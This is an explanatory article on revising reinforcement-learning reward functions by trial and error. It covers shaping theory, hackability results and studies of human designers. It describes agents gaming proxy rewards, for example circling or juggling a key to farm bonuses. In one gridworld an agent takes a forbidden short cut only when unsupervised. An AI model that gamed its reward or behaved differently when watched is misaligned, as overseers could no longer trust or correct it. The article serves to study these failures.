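# Revising reward functions after watching the agent, and whether this removes unintended behaviour

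## Why reward functions are rewritten, and what success would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the joint angles of a robot or the squares of a game board), takes an action and receives a reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the agent's policy. Over thousands or millions of steps, training adjusts the policy to bring in more reward over the long run. Nobody labels the right action at each step, so a designer who wants a particular behaviour has to get it through the reward.

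Experience usually comes in episodes, separate attempts that start afresh and end at success, at failure or at a time limit. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small grid environments in which an episode lasts at most 100 steps, every step costs 1 point, and entering the goal square earns 50 points and ends the episode. An agent that gets there in ten steps totals 40. The quantity that a training algorithm maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

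G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value; at γ = 0.8, a reward only 20 steps away counts for about 1%. Because the algorithm optimises the sum of discounted rewards, a small reward that the agent can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large one it can collect once.

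### Sparse rewards, and what designers add to them

The true objective is the behaviour a designer has in mind, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward most faithful to it is often the simplest, 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it does not. Such a reward is sparse, since nearly every step earns nothing, and agents learn badly from it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that all unsuccessful attempts have the same total reward, so until the agent reaches the goal, the algorithm cannot tell which failures were better. Even after a success, it must work out which actions contributed.

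*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards on a grid puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. After 3,000 episodes with a reward only for reaching the goal, agents solved the puzzle 2.3% of the time. With a hand-written reward for the intermediate stages, they solved it every time.

A dense reward gives the agent feedback at many steps. Designers usually create one through reward shaping, which adds an auxiliary reward F to the original reward r to guide learning. The agent then trains on r + F, a proxy reward that stands in for the true objective. Reward shaping has had large successes, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites the agents that learned the video game Dota 2 as one. It is also risky because F can change which policy is best. The same paper describes a soccer robot that received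 a bonus for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

Leike and colleagues built a simple version of the problem, a boat race on a grid of a few squares. The designer wants the boat to complete laps, and the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn as much by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile, without completing a lap, as by sailing round the track. In the key puzzle of Wang and colleagues, a language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, earning a high total reward but succeeding about 5% of the time.

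These are all examples of reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective. The robot, the boat and the circling agent each repeat a cycle and collect the bonus each time. Potential-based shaping prevents this by building the bonus F so that the best policy stays the same, but most bonuses that designers write do not have the required form. A reward can also fail by leaving something out. Another environment built by Leike and colleagues rewards the agent only for reaching the goal, and an agent that takes the shorter path pushes a box into a place from which it cannot push the box back.

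The designer therefore faces a trade-off. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes some rewards that are easy to learn from but depart from the designer's intent, and others that match the intent but give the agent too little to learn from. Few people get this balance right on the first attempt. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

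### The revision loop

The trial and error has a regular shape, with five steps.

1. Write the reward. A person, or a language model that has read a description of the task and often the environment's source code, writes a function that turns each step into a number. It is usually a short Python program that adds up several terms.
2. Train. A learning algorithm trains an agent on that function, either in full or in a probe run, a short training run whose only purpose is to show how a candidate reward behaves. Wang and colleagues used probe runs of 500 episodes, against 3,000 for the final training.
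3. Summarise the rollouts. A rollout is one recorded run of the agent in its environment. An engineer may watch a few on video. A language model more often receives a rollout summary, which may hold the success rate, the average reward, a curve for each term of the reward, or some frames of video. In *ROOT* (2026), a recent automated system, the program films the trained agent from several angles and keeps the records for later revisions.
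4. Diagnose. The reviser decides what is wrong. Wang and colleagues turned part of this into a rule: if the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate below 0.2, the program warns that the agent may be piling up bonuses without finishing the task.
5. Rewrite. The reviser changes weights, adds terms or removes them, and training starts again.

The whole procedure is called iterative reward design, or "graduate student descent" by people who have done it by hand. Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the writing, diagnosing and rewriting, notably in Eureka, a system that revises reward code using training statistics.

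Automated loops often train agents on several candidate rewards at once and keep the best. To rank the candidates they need a task score, a measure of the trained agent that is separate from the reward, such as its success rate. With S for the task score and A(R) for the policy that training on reward R produces, the search that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* formalises is for

R* = arg max E[S(A(R))]

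over all the rewards that the reviser might write. The true objective appears nowhere in this expression. The loop corrects one stand-in, the proxy reward, against another, the task score, and a fault that leaves the score untouched gives the search nothing to correct. A person who watches the agent may notice such a fault anyway, provided that it is visible and that it occurs in the rollouts on the screen.

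For behaviour that is hard to describe, such as a helpful answer or a graceful gait, developers train a reward model instead of coding the reward. This is a neural network that learns from human or machine judgements to produce the reward. Developers revise it in the same loop, by collecting judgements on what the current agent does and training the network again. An engineer can read a coded reward and find the term that rewards walking in circles, but a network has no such line, so repairing it depends on somebody having judged the right examples.

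### Four results of a revision

If a designer rewrites the reward for the agent that circles to collect its step bonus, one of four things can happen.

- The unintended behaviour is gone. The designer has replaced the step bonus with a single bonus for the key and another for the door, and the agent fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the goal.
- Another unintended behaviour takes its place, which is displacement. The new reward has a bonus for every time the agent picks up the key, and the agent spends the episode picking it up and dropping it.
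- The behaviour persists, unseen by the summary. The agent still walks its laps before it heads for the goal, and the summary reports only the success rate.
- The behaviour is gone, but the agent no longer learns the task. The designer has deleted the step bonus and put nothing in its place, which leaves the agent with the goal reward alone and a success rate near 2.3%.

These cases are invented, but experiments have also produced faults that the score did not reflect. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot trained on a reward from an automated loop scored well on the benchmark's measure of scratching a patient's itch. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, enough to cause severe pain. Video might not have revealed this, since force is hard to see. Two of the researchers rated recordings for whether the robot had done its task.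 Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores on a set of robot-arm exercises (0.78) but only weakly on the care tasks (0.36). Two raters from the research team are a small sample, though the force reading does not depend on them.

Some of the four results are easier to recognise than others. If an agent has stopped learning, the success rate shows it at once, and a loop that ranks rewards by task score will discard the reward responsible. But an agent whose fault has been fixed can produce the same summary as one whose fault the summary misses. Displacement is easy to recognise when the new habit ruins the success rate, as key-juggling does, but not when the habit doesn't interfere with the goal. A rising task score is therefore good evidence that the agent has learned the task, but much weaker evidence that it behaves as the designer intended.

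### What "reliably" requires

A designer who sees the circling stop has observed one agent, after a certain amount of training by one algorithm, in the situations that the loop happened to record. Revision reliably removes the behaviour only if the behaviour would also be absent with a different agent, amount of training, algorithm or set of situations.

The claim has to hold across random seeds, the starting values that determine the chance events in a training run. Loops with a language model have a second source of chance, because the model writes a different reward each time. Wang and colleagues estimated the two separately on the key puzzle. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points among rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt, and 0.3 points among training runs on the same reward. The estimate is rough, but a designer who only retrained the final reward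 with new seeds would have missed nearly all the variation, so a fair test repeats the loop from the beginning.

The fix has to hold under further training, since an agent may find an exploit only after long practice. On another of their puzzles, Wang and colleagues got an average final success rate of 40% when the loop judged each reward after 500 episodes, and 100% when it waited for 800. These averages are imprecise because each comes from only three seeds. Still, if 300 extra episodes can change how the loop judges a reward, that judgement is a poor guide to how the reward will work in a run many times as long.

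A successful revision has to work with other learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues showed that designers can tune a reward so closely to one algorithm or setting that it fails with others, a problem they call reward overfitting. In their experiments, some rewards did well with a discount factor of 0.8 but badly with 0.99 on the same task.

A revision also has to hold in situations that the loop never examined. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody can list the situations that a loop has missed. In one environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can take a short cut across a tile, but it loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present. A supervisor is present in half the episodes. The agent earns the most reward by taking the long route when supervised and the short cut otherwise, so a reviser who reads only supervised episodes will see a well-behaved agent.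 Robotics engineers tend to find such gaps one at a time, as they try the robot in more environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) introduces a method that proposes environments in which the current reward is likely to fail. The method found harder test cases than the designers otherwise met.

Some failures in new situations do not come from the reward. Leike and colleagues also describe a world in which the agent crosses a lake of lava by a bridge, and the bridge is shifted by one square for the test. An agent that has only memorised the old path walks into the lava, even though its reward was correct. No experiment meets all four requirements in full, and most published ones attempt one or two.

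### Kinds of evidence

Theory gives the most general results, because a theorem covers every environment that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has tried. It can therefore rule out a result that an experiment could only fail to find. Its usefulness depends on whether real tasks fit the assumptions. Studies of human designers show which mistakes people make and how often. They usually take place in small environments, where the experimenter can work out the best policy and compare it with what the designer meant.

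Benchmark results can show that a loop raises the task score, but they measure the true objective only as far as the score captures it. They also don't show why the score rose. A loop that trains agents on dozens of rewards and keeps the best will improve even if the reviser ignores all the feedback. Controlled tests therefore hold the number of attempts fixed and remove the feedback or replace it with something less informative.

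People who judge the agent's behaviour between revisions can catch faults that nobody thought to measure, as long as those faults are visible to them. Retraining the reward model between rounds tests whether new judgements can keep up with an agent that changes in response to them. The most direct evidence on displacement comes from experiments in which researchers patch a known exploit, train the agent again and look for the next one. Cases from practice are more realistic than these experiments, but they have no control group, and the developer usually decides which cases become public.

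## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

Singh and colleagues (2010) formalised the search for R*, the reward whose trained policy has the highest task score S, as the reward design problem. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) restates the problem with the condition that the designer can only query S, by training a policy and reading off its score.

The problem's definition includes the learning algorithm, so a loop can satisfy the definition exactly and still produce reward overfitting. The reward also need not resemble S. On the two-handed manipulation tasks in their benchmark, Ma and colleagues use a yes-or-no test of success as S, while the rewards they search through can include terms for anything else that helps the agent learn. A designer would like to know in advance which additions to a reward are harmless, because there are so many possible additions and every query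 requires a training run.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

For one family of additions there is a complete answer. In potential-based shaping the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ is like height. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent gains a bonus for every metre it climbs and loses the same amount for every metre it descends, so it gets no net bonus from a walk that ends where it began.

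With discounting, the cancellation takes a line of algebra. Over its first three steps from s₀ the agent collects

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The sum then approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

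This result allows a cycle to generate shaping reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, although people sometimes describe the result as ruling this out. For example, at γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with Φ = −10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step, forever. The discounted sum of these rewards is 10, but any other policy that starts from the same state also collects 10 in the end, so standing still brings no advantage.

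Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based reward preserves the set of optimal policies in any environment and for any potential function Φ. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) proves this briefly by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal values, which gives the same equation for the shaped problem. Shaping lowers the value of every policy from state s by the same Φ(s), so the ranking of policies does not change and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

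The theorem also has a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward or shifting it by a constant, adding a potential-based bonus is the only change a designer can be sure is safe without knowing anything about the environment's transitions or rewards. A bonus of some other form may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know something about the task to tell. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies.

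Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a step in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle earns more by circling than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported this behaviour in 1998 from a more realistic simulation, in which the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen fixes the problem by giving successive positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step back then gives −4, and going forward and back gives −2 in total, the same as without the bonus.

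The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward r, even if r is wrong. In the gridworld where the agent pushes a box into a place it cannot push it back from, shaping might help the agent learn this behaviour sooner. The theorem also doesn't cover learning speed. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Wiewiora that, for a simple learner that keeps a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as filling the table with Φ before training starts. A bad Φ can therefore mislead the agent for a long time.

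For a revision loop, the useful extension is one by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), which covers a potential that changes while the agent is learning. The shaping term has to use the version of Φ in force when the agent left s and the version in force when it arrived at s′:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The terms then cancel as before, wherever the revisions come from. The pairing is easy to break in practice, because many algorithms train repeatedly on stored experience and a program may combine an old departure value with a new arrival value. This problem does not arise if the loop retrains the agent from scratch in each round, because each round then has a single fixed Φ. So a loop that starts from a faithful r and revises only the potential can never make a bad policy optimal, though it may slow learning.

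A loop that lets a language model write free-form reward code loses the guarantee of policy invariance. Bahrpeyma classes generated reward programs and retrained reward models as reward replacement, because the new reward takes the place of the old one instead of adding to it. Policy invariance is undefined for them unless someone explicitly links them to the original task. Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards carry no such guarantee. The generated code omits the discount correction and may contain other terms, such as penalties for standing still.

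### The key and the door in numbers

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how one patch can lead to a worse problem, and what a sound patch looks like. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, rewards are not discounted, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A competent agent fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the goal in 20 steps.

Suppose the designer adds 0.02 for every forward step, the bonus that went wrong for Wang and colleagues. The 20-step solution then earns at most 1 + 20 × 0.02 = 1.4. An agent that walks in circles and spends half its time turning makes 100 forward steps and earns 2.0. An agent that could keep track of time could earn up to 3.2, with a success rate of 100%, by circling for 180 steps and then solving the puzzle.

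The designer removes the faulty step bonus and instead gives the agent a reward of 0.2 each time it picks up the key. Solving the puzzle now earns 1.2. But an agent that reaches the key at step 10 can repeatedly pick it up and drop it until time runs out, earning 19.2 from 96 pickups. This is 16 times the reward for solving the puzzle, whereas circling under the step bonus earned less than one and a half times as much as solving it.

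The next patch charges 0.2 for every drop. Each pickup and drop now cancel, and the agent has nothing to gain from the cycle.

| Auxiliary reward | Solving in 20 steps | Repeating the cycle for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02 per forward step | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| +0.2 per pickup | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| +0.2 per pickup, −0.2 per drop | 1.2 | 0.2 at most |

The pickup bonus and drop penalty together form a potential-based reward, with Φ = 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. A designer could find these two terms by trial and error, or write down the potential and derive them from it. Deriving them also gives the exact values, which at γ = 0.99 are 0.198 for a pickup, −0.002 for each step holding the key and −0.2 for a drop.

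Another common patch is to give the pickup bonus only once per episode. This stops the juggling, but Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. If the puzzle had an unlocked back way to the goal, the agent would receive 1.0 for taking it and 1.2 for fetching a key it did not need.

### Where an episode ends

The 0.2 left in the last row of the table comes from an agent that still holds the key when time runs out. It is harmless here, but it involves a condition of the theorem that is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as a loan of potential, which the agent receives on one step and gives back on the next. If the episode ends before the agent gives the potential back, the agent keeps it. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every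 terminal state.

If an episode stops after H steps, the shaped return is the original return plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) sets out. The last state, s_H, depends on the policy, so the extra term can favour one policy over another.

Suppose the designer of the key puzzle raises the potential for holding the key from 0.2 to 1.5 and sets it to zero at the goal, but not when time runs out at step 200. An agent that solves the puzzle gains 1.5 at the key, loses that 1.5 at the goal and finishes with 1.0. An agent that fetches the key and waits for time to run out finishes with 1.5. If the designer also sets the potential to zero when time runs out, the agent that waits finishes with 0.

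This matters in practice because time limits are routine in reinforcement learning. The remedy, setting the potential to zero at every ending, has a drawback in tasks that give reward only at the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that all attempts that miss the goal then have the same total return again, which is the difficulty that led designers to add shaping. To speed up learning, the paper's method leaves the final potentials unchanged, which weakens the guarantee.

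### Why an inexact proxy can nearly always mislead

Potential-based shaping helps a designer who already has a faithful reward. Most designers who revise rewards don't have one, and might settle for a proxy that differs from the true objective but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

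J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable over a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. Such a switch would look like progress but make things worse. A switch that leaves either return unchanged does not count as disagreement.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the robot either cleans a room or skips it, with nothing in between, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it can produce ties but never reverses the owner's ranking.

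The pair of rewards becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic on a randomly chosen half of all days, earns 1.5 on average under the true objective and 0.5 under the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 under both, so the proxy ranks it above the first robot and the true objective ranks it below.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. The proof is simplest for policies that may toss a coin at the start of an episode and stick with the result. Two non-trivial unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst one, so every policy can be scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) under each reward. A mixture that plays the best policy with probability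 λ and the worst otherwise scores λ under both. If some policy scored 0.4 under one reward and 0.6 under the other, the mixture with λ = 0.5 would beat it under the first and lose to it under the second, making the pair hackable. Every policy must therefore have the same score under both rewards. The full theorem extends this to policies that choose at random at each step, in any finite environment.

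The result still holds if the set contains only policies within some fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. A designer who thinks training never produces most of these policies therefore can't avoid the result by excluding the worse ones. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

Finite sets of policies are the exception. For any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. The theorem proves only that such a proxy exists. To construct one, a designer would need to know how the true objective ranks the policies in the set.

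Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies that differ only slightly and pairs that no training run would ever reach. It is also symmetric between the proxy and the true reward, so a dish-washing proxy fails the test because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. Hackability is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a general guarantee that an inexact proxy is safe, but it does not establish how often real training finds the bad pairs.

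### What a loop learns from the policies it tests

A loop like Eureka, with its 80 candidates per run, trains and scores a finite number of policies. The exception for finite sets covers only those policies, so the proxy may agree with the true objective on every policy the loop has tried and still be hackable on the rest. If the designer changes the reward or trains for longer, the result will usually be a policy that the loop has not tested.

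Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) prove a guarantee for one such loop in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their algorithm starts from a reference policy, which may be mediocre, and a proxy reward that a person wrote. In each round it trains a policy on the current reward, collects judgements on whether that policy's trajectories are better than the reference policy's, and fits a correction to add to the proxy. They prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy under the true objective. The repaired reward and the true reward are then unhackable relative to the set containing only these two policies.

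The proof needs strong assumptions: the judgements contain no errors, they cover every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, and the repaired reward agrees with all of them. Even then, the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor. In a test on a gridworld where the agent waters tomatoes, the reference policy had learned to water only some of them.

The method did better in experiments than the theorem promises, beating the reference policy in all four test environments. Each result is an average over three seeds, and a program generated the judgements from the known true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than the loop had. In simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, the agents did as well or better. In a simulation of insulin treatment, their performance eventually deteriorated. Longer training had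 led to policies outside the small set on which the reward was known to be right.

### Must repeated patching come to an end?

An informal argument for revising rewards is that each revision removes one way to exploit the reward, so the designer eventually runs out of exploits to fix. This is true if there are finitely many exploits, the designer detects each one, and no patch creates a new one. Starting with n exploits, the designer then needs at most n patches.

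Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built an environment in which the list of failures is complete. A robot has 40 steps to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts squares without visible dirt. The agent can cheat in two ways, by covering dirt with a rug or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei charges a cost of 1 for each and proves that in every episode

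proxy = true + cost,

where "proxy" is the rise in the sensor count and "true" is the number of deliveries. The proof is a count of cases: the robot covers, delivers or abandons each piece of dirt that it deals with. If a rule stops the robot from running up a cost above K, the number of deliveries is at least the proxy total minus K. This is as strong a guarantee as a patch can have, and Osei could prove it because the environment was designed to contain exactly two exploits.

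Osei's trained agent stopped covering dirt, but it fell short of the ideal by delivering only two of the four pieces. Its training used a penalty instead of a hard limit and included demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei reports that the patch eliminated the gaming, yet the final episode still had a cost of 1, which means the agent ended it holding an undelivered piece. The result comes from a single layout, so it gives little evidence of how often this would happen.

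Outside such environments, a finite list of failures can still be far too long to work through one patch at a time. A 5 × 5 grid with four possible moves, for example, has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵. The argument works only if failures fall into a modest number of types, each of which one patch can remove. That is plausible for an exploit such as collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but no theorem establishes it in general.

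Detecting unintended behaviour is a separate problem. Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. The honest policy averaged 3.6 deliveries and a final sensor count of 23.9, while the cheating policy made no deliveries and had a count of 24.0. A revision loop that used the sensor as its task score would rank the cheating policy slightly higher. A failure may also appear only after the designer has checked the agent. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then collapsed suddenly as training continued.

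The premise that no patch creates a new failure is the weakest. The pickup bonus in the key puzzle violates it, and such failures are hard to avoid. By the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, a potential-based patch never changes which policies are optimal. It therefore cannot make a bad policy optimal, but if circling is the best policy under the current reward, it will still be the best after the patch. A patch that removes a bad optimum has to take some other form, and no patch of another form is safe in every environment. The drop charge worked because it made the whole auxiliary reward potential-based and the goal reward was already right, so a designer whose basic reward is wrong cannot use the same fix.

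Learned corrections can also introduce new errors while fixing old ones. The algorithm of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues includes two terms that discourage changing the reward where the original proxy already agreed with the judgements, and that favour lowering the reward for bad behaviour over raising it for good behaviour. When they removed these terms, the updated reward wrongly gave higher reward to poor actions that the reference policy had taken.

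Even if patches create new failures, the loop may still end. Suppose each patch removes one failure and creates m new ones on average. If there are n failures at the start, the expected number of patches is n/(1 − m) as long as m is below 1. Ten failures take 20 patches on average at m = 0.5 and 100 at m = 0.9. At m = 1 the expected number is infinite. The value of m in any given setting has to be determined by experiment.

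One version of the argument does have a theorem behind it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also analyse a variant of their algorithm for the case in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a trajectory. Judgements may contain errors, as long as the chance of preferring a trajectory grows in a known way with its advantage in return. The total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds then grows no faster than about √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. This setting makes each premise of the argument more exact. The designer is missing a fixed list of weights instead of an open list of failures. Among policies that could still be optimal, the algorithm seeks out the comparisons it is most uncertain about, so errors cannot stay hidden indefinitely. It also refits the correction to all past judgements, which keeps a new patch from simply undoing an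 old one. However, the features must be known in advance, and somebody who knew every feature that mattered would have solved much of the original problem. In their own experiments, the researchers turned the exploration off because the required calculations are intractable in complex environments.

### The error in picking the best score

Even if none of these difficulties arises, when a loop generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best, its result will look better than it is. Suppose each candidate's task score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise vary equally. A candidate is then equally likely to reach the top by being good or by being lucky. On average, half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate is noise.

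The size of that lead depends on the number of candidates. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 80 independent candidates has an expected score 3.4 above the mean. About 1.7 of this is real quality, and the rest is noise. The search still helps, since a candidate picked at random would have an expected gain of zero, but anyone who reports the winning score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. In practice the candidates are not independent, because the reviser writes later ones after seeing the earlier winners. The reviser may then spend a round building on a reward that scored well only by chance.

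Repeated measurement reduces the error. If the loop trained five agents on every candidate and averaged their scores, noise would account for one sixth of the winner's lead instead of half, but this would take 400 training runs instead of 80. Selecting on single runs and then measuring only the winner again takes fewer runs. Ma and colleagues do this by training five new agents on each final reward. This removes the lucky training run from the reported figure but doesn't improve the choice.

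Fresh runs help only with the part of the error that changes from run to run. If a candidate scores well because its agent exploits a gap between the task score and the true objective, the new agents will probably exploit it too. Osei's cheating policy got the same sensor count, 24.0, on all 20 layouts, so averaging would not have lowered it.

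## Studies of human designers who work by trial and error

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners about how they revise reward functions. Eighteen judged a reward by watching the agent after training, and 15 plotted some measure of performance. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving before it was good enough, compared with seven who had changed it because the agent was exploiting a loophole. A change meant to help the agent learn can also change which policy is best, but a designer who sees the learning curve rise has little reason to check for this.

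### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small environment that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps on a 4 × 4 grid (6 × 6 in some experiments) with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. It can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating removes hunger for one step. An agent that is not thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

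A reward here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The true objective is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. A designer can shape the reward by, for example, rewarding the agent for not being thirsty. The reward cannot depend on location, so the designer has few ways to overfit.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

The definition of reward overfitting compares two rewards. Write M(r, D) for the average true score of agents that train on reward r in a set D of learning settings, where a setting is an algorithm, its parameters and an environment. A reward r₁ overfits a smaller set D₁ if there is another reward r₂ with

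M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

A designer who tests only in D₁ will choose r₁, although r₂ is better across the wider range.

To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues built reward functions from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped those that obviously fail, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values. They ranked the reward functions by the number of steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes, then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the estimates).

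They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. When they compared rankings from different discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5), τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. For the two learning rates, it was 0.11. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.12 means the rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

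In one extreme case, with the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99. Each average comes from 1,000 further training runs, so chance does not explain the difference.

The low correlations have other causes besides overfitting. Averages over ten runs are noisy, which weakens any correlation. The discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward, so some rewards may have failed at a new discount factor because they no longer described the task. But this can't explain the equally weak correlation between learning rates, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best.

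The reward that came first at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], generalised better than the others. It is the true objective with a different scale and zero point, a change that doesn't affect the ranking of policies because every episode has the same length. In 1,000 new runs at each of the other two discount factors, it did at least as well as the reward that had originally come first there. Those original results came from only ten runs per reward, and part of the winners' lead was noise. At the higher learning rate, however, a shaped reward clearly beat it.

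A second experiment compared Q-learning with three neural-network methods, PPO, A2C and DDQN, by training agents on 107 handwritten rewards, all correct in at least the easier layouts. The correlation was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, 0.13 between PPO and Q-learning, and between −0.08 and −0.01 for the other four pairs. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced the largest gap. Over 5,000 episodes, DDQN agents spent 232,055 steps without hunger and A2C agents spent 107. When the researchers repeated this comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference. Some of the gap was expected to shrink because they had picked this case for its size. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective.

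### Thirty practitioners at work

The handwritten rewards came from a study in which Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were graduate students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its parameters, thought aloud as they worked, trained at least three agents and submitted their best combination. During training, the software plotted the true objective and the return under the participant's own reward, and showed a map of where the agent had been. Participants could also watch the agent, so they had a better summary of its rollouts than most designers get.

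Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], yet 97% of participants shaped their reward. The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under the true objective. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed (83%). With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did (47%).

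Eleven participants therefore submitted a reward that was right in the easy layout and wrong in the hard one. Each new agent got one of 12 layouts at random, so a participant who trained four agents saw at most a third of the layouts. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes that designers make errors of this kind. Assisted reward design looks for environments that expose these errors.

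The study also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried and dropped a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Participant P20 dropped a reward that gave DDQN agents about 28 steps without hunger per episode and submitted one that gave them 0.2.

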